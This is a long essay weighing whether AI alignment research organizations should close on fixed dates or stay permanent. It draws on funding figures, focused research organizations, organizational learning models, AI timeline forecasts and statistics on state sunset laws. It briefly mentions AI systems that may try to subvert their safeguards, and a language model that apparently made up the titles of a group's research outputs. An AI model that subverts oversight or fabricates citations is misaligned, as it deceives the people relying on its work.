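# Should alignment research organizations be built to expire?

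## What it means to build a research organization to expire

Anyone who founds or funds a research organization decides how long it should last, even if they never discuss it. A time-limited organization closes by a set date or when it completes a set task, while a permanent institute has no planned end, although its money may still run out. According to *Limited-life foundations* (2025), a report from the Canadian philanthropy research network PhiLab, families who set up charitable foundations once rarely thought about an end. In AI alignment, the decision now involves large sums of money.

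Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses a slightly wider definition, under which systems must also avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. The work includes training methods, attempts to understand a model's internal workings, and mathematical research on what training can guarantee.

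Company teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their rivals do a large part of alignment research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense" do just one kind of company work, adjusting models by optimizing their outputs. Nonprofits also contribute, such as Redwood Research, which studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their safeguards. So do university researchers, including some outside computer science. The first 60 grants from UK AISI's Alignment Project included one to economists at Yale and MIT. Government institutes both do research and fund it.

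These employers are not fully separate. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for that first round, and £5.6 million of the project's £27 million came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the institute already had a grantmaking process running and a pool of proposals that experts had reviewed.

New organizations are appearing fast. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, lists seven research organizations, two of which date from the summer of 2026: the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), led by cryptographers, and Resolution, which works on alignment theory and on automating alignment research. Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025.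 It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its *Project Tailwind* is an open call for people to found more organizations.

Resolution alone received $160 million, about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years and expect to raise more money after that. Their launch post doesn't give a date for the organization to close.

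### Five arrangements

People use "time-limited" loosely, for at least five arrangements that work differently.

- A fixed closing date ends the organization itself. Focused research organizations (FROs), nonprofit teams that work like start-ups to build one tool, dataset or technology, come close to this. Rodriques and Marblestone (2020), in *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, proposed five to seven years of funding for each, with renewal only in exceptional cases.
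- A sunset clause ends a law, agency or organization on a set date unless someone actively renews it. Under a US law of 1972, each federal advisory committee lapses after two years unless the government renews it for another two or a statute sets a different term, as McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, explains.
- Closure on completing a task has a finishing line and no dependable date. The Human Genome Project, the example in ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), took 13 years to map and sequence human DNA.
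- A fixed-term grant ends the money, and the recipient may carry on. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, has a new grant of $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving had already supported it for four.
- A permanent agency can let its programmes and staff appointments expire while the agency continues. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, is the standard example.

A closing date and a sunset clause both make closure the default, but a sunset clause allows renewal, which gives staff a reason to spend the final year campaigning for it. A three-year grant doesn't set a default either way. Nobody describes Epoch AI as an organization that will close in three years, and its staff presumably don't plan for it to.

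Real organizations also mix the arrangements. The "exceptional" renewals in the original FRO proposal are a weak sunset clause. According to Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, the people who now launch FROs look for tasks that a team can complete in three to seven years, so the team should finish its task at about the end date. If it doesn't, somebody has to decide whether the organization closes on that date or when the task is done.

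### The case for each form

The case for an end date starts with urgency. If only a few years matter, an organization should use its people and money in those years rather than save them for a later time when they may not be needed. RESI describes a "limited window" in which the basic architecture of superintelligence is still open. A deadline also keeps an organization focused. Rodriques and Marblestone wanted FROs to be "expressly time-bound" to prevent mission creep and organizational ageing. An end date makes it easier to stop, too, because staff whose salaries depend on a problem have a motive not to notice that they have solved it, or that their approach will never work. *Fixing bad incentives in EA*, a forum post about charities in the effective altruism movement, proposes that funders hesitate to renew funding after about ten years and give severance pay to the staff of any organization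 that honestly announces it is no longer useful. William O. Douglas made an older argument about capture when, as chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, he urged President Roosevelt to abolish every agency within ten years of its creation, before the industries it regulated could take it over. By Douglas's account, which McMurtry reproduces, Roosevelt was delighted but did nothing. An alignment nonprofit faces a similar risk if it relies on AI companies for access to models and its staff may want jobs there.

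Advocates of permanence reply that the hardest alignment problems take a long time to solve. RESI takes modern cryptography as its model, a field whose basic inventions have withstood decades of attack, and admits that "foundations take time to mature". A group that has worked together for ten years knows things that no report contains, and that knowledge is lost when the group closes. People with mortgages and tenured alternatives want a job that will exist in five years. One commenter under *Fixing bad incentives in EA* objected that term limits would destroy useful projects and push out experienced staff, when funders can already refuse money to anyone who performs badly. Permanence also protects the ability to say unwelcome things. The founders of Resolution chose not to join an AI company partly because "we might need to yell", and a researcher who must find a new employer next spring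 will be less willing to speak out. An institute with its own endowment would also not depend on the value of AI companies. Such dependence is a current concern because Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings.

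Urgency is a weaker argument for an end date than it seems, because an organization can move quickly without planning to close. Coefficient Giving cites the possible arrival of transformative AI within a few years as its reason for deciding faster. The same belief leads it to want organizations to grow now, because they "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans".

The independence argument also has a gap, since a permanent institute is independent only if nobody can easily withdraw its money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient Giving as the sole funder at the start, with $108 million as a base and the other $52 million conditional on hiring success and computing needs. Such an organization has no end date, but its single funder could still end it by refusing further money. On job security, Marblestone and Gamick had worried that scientists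 would not leave academic posts for an untested kind of organization. They found that recruitment was not an obstacle, although technology companies outbid them for some senior positions. They have an interest in saying this because they run the organization that launches FROs, but they also report many things that went wrong.

### What would count as drift, loss or dispersal

Three concerns recur in arguments about end dates, and people often invoke them without saying what they would expect to see.

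Mission drift is the gradual movement of an organization's work away from its founding purpose. An observer can detect it by sorting each year's projects or spending by whether they serve the founding statement, then looking for a falling share that no announced decision explains. A new method for the same purpose is not drift, and neither is an open decision by the board to change the purpose, though that decision may be a mistake. The founders of Resolution say they fear a pull towards urgent safety work on systems short of superintelligence, which they think has narrowed research inside the companies and could narrow their own. Somebody could check for this drift in 2028 by sorting Resolution's projects in the same way. The method would be useless at an organization whose charter promised only to make AI safe, because almost any project would qualify.

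Knowledge retention means keeping what an organization has learned usable after people leave or it closes. A new team that reruns an old experiment or extends the old code without contacting the people who wrote it is better evidence of retention than a server full of files. A team that spends six months on an approach its predecessors had already abandoned suggests that knowledge was lost. Tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and often cannot write down fully, is the hardest to retain. Resolution's founders put research judgement in this category, such as knowing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. People acquire this judgement through long experience and close mentoring, and the founders think current AI models do not yet have it to the degree that the best researchers do.

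Outside records are a poor substitute for an organization's own account of its work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* was based only on public information and about two hours of work per entry. A commenter from AE Studio, one of the groups in it, then pointed out that the titles of the group's three listed outputs appeared to have been made up by a language model. If AE Studio had closed, it would have had nobody to point out the error or supply the real titles.

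Talent continuity is whether skilled people stay in the field, and keep working together, when a job or organization ends. People can stay in the field but stop working together, so measuring continuity takes two numbers: the share of former staff who still do alignment research after, say, one year and three years, and the number of former colleagues who still share an employer or publish jointly. Moving to an AI company's alignment team counts as staying in the field, but moving to the same company's sales software does not. The field may also keep people whom their employer loses. For example, Resolution began when researchers from UK AISI's alignment team joined forces with Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Those researchers stayed in alignment and kept working together, but the government institute lost its chief scientist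 even though it had not closed.

### Judging evidence from elsewhere

No study appears to compare time-limited and permanent organizations in alignment research. The field is young and has few organizations to compare. Founders who choose an end date probably also choose tasks that suit one, so even a careful comparison might measure the effect of the tasks rather than the end date. The nearest direct comparison is of charitable foundations. The Urban Institute, an American policy research organization, compared the characteristics, grantmaking and self-assessments of limited-life and perpetual foundations, and interviewed some that planned to close. But foundations mostly give money away, so they have less technical know-how to lose than a laboratory does, and their self-assessments are weak evidence of how well they perform.

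Most of the evidence therefore comes by analogy, and how useful an analogy is depends on what expires, who decides, and whether anyone can finish the work.

The losses depend on what expires. Staff may keep their desks and shared files when a grant ends, but they lose both when the organization closes. It also matters who decides, because a date the founders set in advance binds everybody, while a decision left to the end invites insiders to lobby and gives the funder power over them.

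The most disputed question about alignment is whether anyone can finish the work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, wants AI development to stop until "the alignment problem has been solved", which implies that the work can be finished. Großmann (2026) quotes that passage in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and rejects it. Human intentions vary between people and change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves, so alignment has no fixed target. Even with a fixed target, Großmann argues, no general procedure can certify that a complex system will meet it in every situation the system may encounter. Part of the argument rests on a mathematical result that, for sufficiently expressive systems, deciding whether a non-trivial alignment property holds over all possible inputs is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly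 in every case.

If Großmann is right, an organization founded to solve alignment could never finish its task and close. Much less follows for organizations with smaller tasks, because the mathematical results concern the worst case, and Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A team can finish a dataset or a proof about one class of training method, but a team that audits each new model cannot finish while companies keep releasing models. Whether an organization can close on completion therefore depends far more on its particular task than on whether alignment as a whole can be solved.

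The main analogies answer the three questions differently.

| Analogy | What expires | Who decides | Can anyone finish the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset laws | An agency's legal authority | Legislators, at each review | Seldom; most agencies have continuing duties |
| Scientists who lose a grant or a team | Money, or a working group | A funder, an employer or chance | Seldom; the research question outlasts the grant |
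| DARPA and similar agencies | Programmes and staff terms | The agency's managers | Often, for a single programme |
| Research centres on fixed-term funding | A grant | The funder | Partly |
| Focused research organizations | The organization | Founders and funders, largely in advance | Usually, because founders pick tasks that can end |
| Limited-life foundations | The endowment and the staff's jobs | The donor or trustees | They can finish spending; the cause usually continues |

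FROs most closely resemble a time-limited alignment organization in what expires and who decides. They are a poor match for an open-ended alignment programme in whether the work ends, because their founders ruled out open-ended work before they began. Sunset laws are a better match there, since they cover work that, like auditing new models, never ends. But a legislature makes the decision, and no alignment nonprofit depends on a legislature for its existence.

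## What theory predicts about end dates, and how AI timelines change the answer

An end date affects a research organization long before it closes, because everyone will leave at once and risky choices have less time to succeed. Organization theorists and economists have formally modeled both effects. They had companies and universities in mind, so their models are more useful for showing what the value of an end date depends on than for deciding whether to have one.

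### Turnover and stale beliefs

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) simulated an organization of 50 people trying to learn about a world they never observe directly. The world has 30 features, each with a true value of 1 or −1. Each person starts with a random belief about each feature: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The organization also has a "code", the official beliefs in its rules and procedures, which starts at 0 for every feature.

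People and the code then learn from each other. Where the code contains a belief, each person who disagrees adopts it with a fixed probability, called the rate of socialization. The code moves towards the majority view among people who currently have more features right than it does. Knowledge grows only through this copying, which also spreads the code's mistakes. Eventually the people and the code all agree, and learning stops whether or not they are right. Slow socialization leads to more knowledge in the end because the code can learn only from people whose beliefs still differ from it.

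March then let people leave at random and replaced them with newcomers who had random beliefs. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. Turnover lowered the accuracy of the code after 20 periods when socialization was slow, but a moderate amount raised it when socialization was fast. Newcomers could help because the code already contained most of what the veterans knew, while a newcomer was occasionally right about something the code had wrong.

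March's most important result for AI concerns a changing world, in which each feature had a 2% chance of flipping every period. At that rate, a code that was right about everything and then froze would be right about only three-quarters of the features 17 periods later. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then sank to the level of guessing, because people who all agree have no way to correct themselves. When one person in ten left each period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

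Closing an organization is much more drastic than the turnover in March's simulation, so the benefits of that turnover don't show that old organizations need to close. Closure removes all 50 people at once, and it also wipes the code unless a successor inherits it. Newcomers were useful to March's organization because the code survived and could be updated from their beliefs. A fresh start would beat an organization that nobody had left for decades, but so would steady recruitment, with less disruption.

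The stronger argument for closure is that some permanent institutes recruit badly. March warned that turnover does much less good if the recruits already think like the organization. Alignment is a small field, and Resolution's founders expect to compete with other new groups for the same few experienced researchers. A permanent institute may therefore keep hiring people who share its beliefs. A successor organization may do the same, particularly if it hires the staff of the one that just closed.

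Later simulations mostly support moderate turnover. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* adds several realistic features to March's model and finds that low turnover still helps and still offsets socialization that is too fast. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) lets people learn directly from each other and makes part of their knowledge tacit, meaning that it can't be codified. Tacit knowledge counts against closure, because a successor could inherit every file and still not know everything the old organization knew.

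March also noticed that, in a changing world, an organization gains from turnover, but each person in it gains from staying while others come and go. March expected people to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for everyone else. The staff of a time-limited organization would have the same reason to ask for an exception when its end date arrives.

### Early failure and long horizons

March's article also offers an explanation for drift. Familiar work brings quick, fairly certain rewards, while the rewards of new work are distant and doubtful, so an organization that learns from experience tends to do more of what it is already good at. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) asked how an employer could counteract this tendency.

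Manso's worker has two periods and two methods. The familiar method succeeds with a known probability, *p*. The new method has an unknown probability of success, which the worker initially expects to be *e*, lower than *p*. If it succeeds once, the worker revises that expectation to *q*, which is higher than *p*. Exploring means trying the new method first, keeping it if it works, and otherwise going back to the familiar one. The worker gives up some expected success in the first period to get information for the second. After rearrangement, Manso's condition for exploring to pay is:

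*e* ≥ *p* / (1 + (*q* − *p*))

If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.7, the new method is worth trying when its initial chance of success is at least 0.42, even though the familiar method offers 0.5. Manso points out that more periods would justify a larger sacrifice, because the worker could use the information for longer. With *n* years left, and a worker who chooses a method for good after the first year's result, the last bracket becomes (*n* − 1)(*q* − *p*). The same illustrative values then give these thresholds:

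| Years left | Lowest initial chance of success worth trying |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

A team with ten years left should try some ideas that a team with two years left should reject. In its final year, a team should not try anything that looks worse than the familiar method.

The relevant period is how long somebody can use the discovery, which may be much longer than the organization's life. If other laboratories read the results and build on them, a five-year organization can rationally try a ten-year idea. Manso makes a similar point about teams, where one person's discovery helps everybody. Staff may still be cautious, because their next job depends on what they can show when the organization closes.

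The second half of the model adds an employer who cannot see which method the worker uses, and a worker who can also shirk. A bonus for early success would discourage exploration, because the familiar method is the surest way to earn it. The cheapest contract that produces exploration pays nothing for a first-period success. It rewards two successes in a row, and it pays more for a failure followed by a success than for a success followed by a failure. If the new method is very likely to fail at first, the employer may even pay for the early failure, since that is the best available evidence that the worker tried it. Manso's *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) lists academic tenure, debtor-friendly bankruptcy laws and golden parachutes as real arrangements that protect people who fail. It also summarizes a laboratory experiment Manso ran with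 Florian Ederer, in which tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success encouraged innovation. Studies of scientists on long-horizon grants support the same conclusion.

Manso also proves that a series of short contracts is as good as a long-term commitment for getting familiar work done, but always costs more when the goal is exploration. If the new method is demanding enough for the worker, no series of short contracts will produce any exploration. The threat of dismissal after an early failure discourages shirking, but it also pushes people towards methods that they know will work.

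None of this counts against a fixed closing date, which applies whether the team succeeds or fails, so a bad second year carries no penalty. Seven years of funding that the funder cannot withdraw, with severance pay at the end, would meet most of Manso's conditions, whereas a nominally permanent institute that has to justify a new grant every year would not. The harm comes from closing an organization if a review after two years finds poor results, and funders can do that with or without a fixed closing date.

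Alignment research fits the model badly in one respect. Manso's worker learns at the end of the first period whether the new method worked, and exploration fails without that feedback. But Resolution's founders describe distinguishing real progress from apparent progress as the key difficulty in automating their research. A team that can't tell whether its first three years succeeded will gain little from a contract that gives it seven more.

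### The last years before a deadline

The final row of the table predicts that people will stop exploring as the end approaches. The nearest evidence comes from two studies of companies, cited in Manso's survey of earlier research. They found that short-termism is more common among chief executives near retirement and in firms whose institutional shareholders change often. Researchers whose laboratory is about to close presumably have an even stronger motive to produce something quick and presentable because, unlike most retiring chief executives, they need another job.

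Some of this behaviour is useful. A team building a dataset ought to spend its last year on documentation and bug fixes rather than new ideas. A team partway through an uncertain theoretical programme loses much more, because it may have nothing to tidy up and its staff will fill the time with small papers and job applications. If the organization lasts only three years, one cautious year takes up a third of its time.

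### A worked example

Nobody has measured the drift of an alignment organization, so this example uses invented numbers to show how these effects combine. Suppose that an organization's yearly output starts at 1 and falls by 10% a year through drift. It also loses half of its first year's output to starting up and half of its last year's output to closing.

Over ten years, a permanent institute produces 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, for a total of 6.51. Subtracting 0.5 for starting up leaves 6.01. A five-year organization produces 4.10 but loses 0.5 at the start and 0.33 at the end, leaving 3.27. Two of them in succession produce 6.53, more than the permanent institute.

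The order is easy to reverse:

| Assumptions | One permanent institute | Two five-year organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% drift, no know-how lost | 6.01 | 6.53 |
| 5% drift, no know-how lost | 7.53 | 7.23 |
| 10% drift, successor starts 20% lower because know-how was lost | 6.01 | 5.88 |

The two forms do equally well if drift is about 6.6% a year and no know-how is lost, or if drift is 10% a year and the successor starts about 16% below its predecessor. A founder's estimates could easily fall on either side of these break-even points.

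The example favors end dates because it assumes the permanent institute does nothing to reduce its drift. If good recruitment cut drift from 10% to 5%, the institute would yield 7.53, one unit more than the two short-lived organizations yield at 10%. Closure is worth its drawbacks only when milder remedies have failed or nobody will apply them.

It also undervalues new organizations, because it adds up output as though two mediocre results were worth one good one. In March's second model, about competition to come first, variety matters more than average quality as the number of competitors grows, so several independent projects can beat one coordinated effort even if they are worse on average. If alignment needs only one approach to succeed, a new organization with new people is another attempt. Resolution's founders instead want many approaches in one organization. They argue that if separate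 groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, the groups will have few chances to improve one another's ideas.

The same numbers show why staff may not believe in a deadline that the funder can extend. In the first row of the table, renewing at the end of year five is worth 1.45 over the next two years, because the old organization produces 0.59 and then 0.53, and renewal avoids the 0.33 loss from closing. Closing and starting again is worth slightly less, at 1.40 (0.5 plus 0.9). Over three years closure is better, by 2.21 to 1.93, leaving out the successor's own closing losses. A funder who plans two years ahead will therefore renew every time, although replacement is the better policy over the decade.

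Staff can make the same calculation, and if they expect renewal, they will behave like employees of a permanent institute that holds a fundraising campaign every five years. The deadline will then have done some harm without preventing any drift. Manso describes a similar problem in venture capital, where the partners who run a fund keep projects alive longer than they should because they take a share of the profits without an equal share of the losses.

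Manso counts this softness as an advantage, because people explore more when they expect their backers to be patient. A funder who wants both patience and a believable end date has to guarantee that it will not close the organization early for poor results or extend it for good ones. Severance pay that staff receive only if the organization closes on time would make the date more credible and also serve as Manso's protection against failure.

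### What the AI timetable changes

Ten years is a long planning period in AI. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Some forecasters expect more than that, sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. By then, roughly, a company would choose AI researchers with no humans over the world's best human researchers with no AI. Their largest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,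 estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The forecasts have been unstable. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later the whole group had moved to 2027, and they admit that even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so much acceleration by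 November below 4%. Anyone who had used the August forecasts to set a closing date in a charter would have wanted to change it before the end of the year.

Short timelines weaken the main argument for an end date. In the worked example, 10% drift reduces output by 35% over a decade but by less than 10% over the first three years. If only those three years count, drift hardly matters and a successor has no time to repay its start-up costs. An organization founded in January 2027 to run for five years would still be open on every date mentioned above, so its closing date would mainly affect recruitment and morale.

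The danger is that the critical period arrives a little later than people expect. A five-year organization works at half strength in its fifth year. If the critical period falls in that year, and a year of work then is worth more than about 2.6 ordinary years, the permanent institute does better even with 10% drift and no lost know-how. If it falls in year seven, the end date is the better choice, because the successor produces 0.9 against the institute's 0.53. Forecasts moved so far in a single autumn that nobody can know in advance which case will apply.

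Late work could well be worth several times as much as early work. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who wants the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. Each year the funder saves money or spends it on building up research, which includes skilled researchers as well as their findings, and influence over AI developers. Spending has diminishing returns, and research can lose value as methods change. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the probability of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. The model searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest overall probability of success, weighting the probability of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives that year.

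The best spending schedules used between 5% and 35% of capital a year, while the effective altruism community was spending at most 3%. The 35% rate applies when AGI is likely around 2030 and the safety problem is hard. At that rate, ignoring returns and new donations, 12% of the original capital would remain after five years.

Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a final period in which the funder knows that AGI is close. Success became 36% more likely in relative terms if the funder could spend 10% of the money in the last six months, and 56% more likely if it could spend 20% in the last year. The funder would need working organizations to spend that money on. It can save cash for an emergency, but a laboratory that recently closed can't reassemble its staff in six months, and a new one would still be setting up.

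The exact figures deserve little trust because they depend on inputs that Cook and Corlouer guessed and invite readers to replace. Their heaviest spending begins after the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, and a commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* asked whether that result was absurd enough to discredit the model. In the simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the optimal spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with aggressive timelines. In both models, the optimal rate is higher when timelines are shorter.

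However, a funder can spend quickly on institutes with no end date. In Cook and Corlouer's terms, a closure that scatters researchers shrinks the research stock that the money was meant to build.

According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, experienced researchers who can start immediately probably have the most effect on preventing an AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated within a couple of years. Funders have more effect if automation takes closer to ten years, because very short timelines leave too little time to launch projects or train staff. Researchers therefore have reason to hurry, while funders have reason to save some money for later. This favors a long-lived funder that supports organizations with different lifespans.

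Bostrom (2026) gives another reason to expect the value of safety work to peak late. Bostrom's models weigh the interests of people alive today, and in many versions the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Safety researchers would have a lot to do during that pause, and only organizations that still existed could take part.

An obvious remedy is a clause that postpones closure in an emergency, but it works only if it names a specific trigger and somebody outside the organization decides whether that trigger has occurred. Otherwise the end date becomes renewable, and staff will treat it that way, because people in AI safety can honestly describe almost any year as an emergency.

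### Whether alignment has a finish line

An organization could close when it completes its task instead of on a fixed date, if the task can be completed. Theory offers the best hope of completing it. Resolution's founders observe that a very complete theory of deep learning would make some alignment problems trivial, because researchers could rule out certain behaviour by examining the training data and process. They have the more modest goal of asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some algorithms that learn from rewards, but not for neural networks. The founders hope to find them for neural networks under assumptions about training that real networks may not strictly satisfy.

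A theorem stays true when a new model appears, but the model may violate one of its assumptions, so somebody has to check them again for each model. The founders accept that even after a formal proof, further experiments could always add confidence. An organization could reasonably close after proving its theorem if somebody else took over the checking.

Most current work is less durable. Resolution's founders call the AI companies' methods essentially reactive, meaning that they work but give little insight into when they will fail. The methods therefore have to be tested again on each new model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure, so a test that a team finished last year may no longer reveal much. A change in how AI systems are trained could make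 even more work obsolete. Forethought's note suggests that today's systems may be unusually safe because they learn human values from human text, while a system trained from scratch to win at something would be harder to align. Results about today's systems might not apply to a system trained that way.

The claim that each new model reopens the work is therefore closer to the truth for most of today's alignment research. Cook and Corlouer's curve implies a weaker kind of ending, in which the problem is never finished but further research eventually adds very little. An organization could close then if it could recognize that point.

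Human alignment research might also end because machines take it over. OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. A human laboratory might therefore plan to close when AI research is automated, but it would then disband people who can check such a system independently, just when they would be most valuable. Somebody has to decide whether to trust the machines with alignment work, and Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

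Automation is also a poor trigger for a legal document. Cotra (2026) warns in *Six milestones for AI automation* that when a milestone seems only a few years away, changing its definition can double or triple the median forecast. Cotra defines full automation as the point at which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%, and calls this threshold fairly arbitrary. An outside nonprofit could not observe this, since even METR, with unusual access, had to leave out most of its best evidence. A theorem, a dataset or a published tool is a much better trigger because outsiders can see whether it exists.

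### Restarting with automated researchers

Automation should make some parts of restarting an organization easier, which would strengthen the case for end dates. Forethought points out in its note that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can take on as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without searching for them. Suppose the output lost to starting up in the worked example falls from half a year's worth to a quarter. With 5% drift, the permanent institute's lead shrinks from 0.29 to 0.04. With 10% drift and a successor that starts 20% lower, the two short-lived organizations now come out slightly ahead, 6.33 to 6.26.

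Automation may also put more of an organization's know-how into files. Resolution's founders expect much of their early work to be mundane: instructions for coding agents, tools that let one company's model check another's, and routines for testing code. A successor could copy these in an afternoon. Money for computing is just as easy to move, because canceling a subscription doesn't require severance pay.

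The agents' abilities are still uneven, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of the time at complex programming for the systems that run its models. A new laboratory that rents its models would need little of that programming, but it would still need people with good research judgement. Resolution's founders plan to build their organization around such people, and they are not confident that automated alignment research will work in time.

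Other start-up costs may rise. Automated research uses a great deal of computing, and Resolution's founders wanted $100 million to $150 million to start and ten times that if the method worked. They also expect AI companies to withhold their strongest models from outside groups that lack good security, and they chose to build one large organization partly to spread the cost of security. A successor would have to build secure systems again and persuade the companies to trust it. If these expenses raised start-up costs to a full year's output, the advantage of two five-year organizations at 10% drift would almost vanish, at 5.53 against 5.51. A permanent host could avoid most of the repeated expense by holding computing contracts and security arrangements while the research teams inside it came and went.

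## Statistical studies of sunset laws and the survival of agencies

American states have put end dates on public agencies since 1976, when Colorado passed the first modern sunset law. Thirty-six states had enacted one by 1982 (Underhill and Ayres, *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, 2022), so these laws are by far the largest source of evidence on organizations that close unless renewed. Most of the agencies do work very different from alignment research, such as licensing barbers, regulating insurance or managing rivers. But their staff face the same default of closure as the staff of a time-limited laboratory, and researchers have had almost fifty years to study the results.

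### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas has one of the best-documented systems. According to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), state law gives each agency a date on which it closes unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. The agency first writes an evaluation of itself. The commission's staff then investigate, starting with whether Texas still needs the agency, and publish their recommendations. The commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, hears testimony and votes on what to propose. If the legislature doesn't pass the resulting bill, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business. According to Mulverhill's *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (2017), an article for the state comptroller, the whole process takes almost two years.

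Texas currently has review dates for 134 bodies. It leaves out most of its universities but includes two research institutes, one for cancer, due for review in 2029, and one for dementia, due in 2035.

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission credits its reviews with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it. The commission's figures rely heavily on forecasts. For example, it expects the 2025 reviews to save $135 million over five years. A footnote attributes the entire net saving to the prison department, mostly because staff estimated that the state would save money by placing inmates in rehabilitation programmes sooner. The commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) puts the department's savings at $151 million over five years, with only $1.5 million of that in the first two.

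Texas was not going to close its prisons either, and the legislature continued the department for 12 years. An ordinary audit might have led to the same recommendation. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) repeats the $135 million as evidence that sunset provisions work, without mentioning where the figure comes from.

### Most reviews end in renewal

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, equal to 7% of the number of reviews, and abolished another 54 but transferred or merged their work.

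The Texas Lottery Commission closed in 2025. Reviewers had found that it was often passive and lacked a clear vision, and the legislature declined to pass the bill to continue it. The lottery carried on under another agency, with a new end date in September 2029. A tally of closures would count this as a success for the sunset process, although most of the work continued.

Other states show a similar pattern. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states and found that 104, or 21%, ended a board or a law. Ohio accounts for 79 of those because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. The figure for the other ten states was about 11%, and Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended none. Renewal often came with significant changes, though. In a small and admittedly unscientific sample of 15 reports, seven led to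 renewal with such changes and five to renewal without them.

Some of the near-closures were accidents. In 2009 the Texas legislature failed to pass the bill to continue the state's transport department, and in 2017 it failed to pass the bills for the Texas Medical Board and four boards that license mental health workers. Both failures led to special sessions. Texas was never going to stop building roads or licensing doctors, and the medical board's next review is in 2033. Mulverhill writes that the threat of abolition is usually enough to get sunset bills passed, so the threat puts at least as much pressure on legislators as on the agency.

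A legal reviewer quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, found that Idaho's regulations were "more or less automatically extended under sunset review".

Many states lost interest in sunset reviews. In a 1990 survey that Underhill and Ayres cite, Richard Kearney found that twelve states had stopped theirs. The reasons included the time and money required, heavy lobbying, little public participation, and disappointment that so few agencies closed. Baugus and Bose list five states that had repealed their sunset laws by 2010, and Florida followed in 2011. They also mention a Texas senator who had served twice on the sunset commission and proposed abolishing it, arguing that it had outlived its usefulness.

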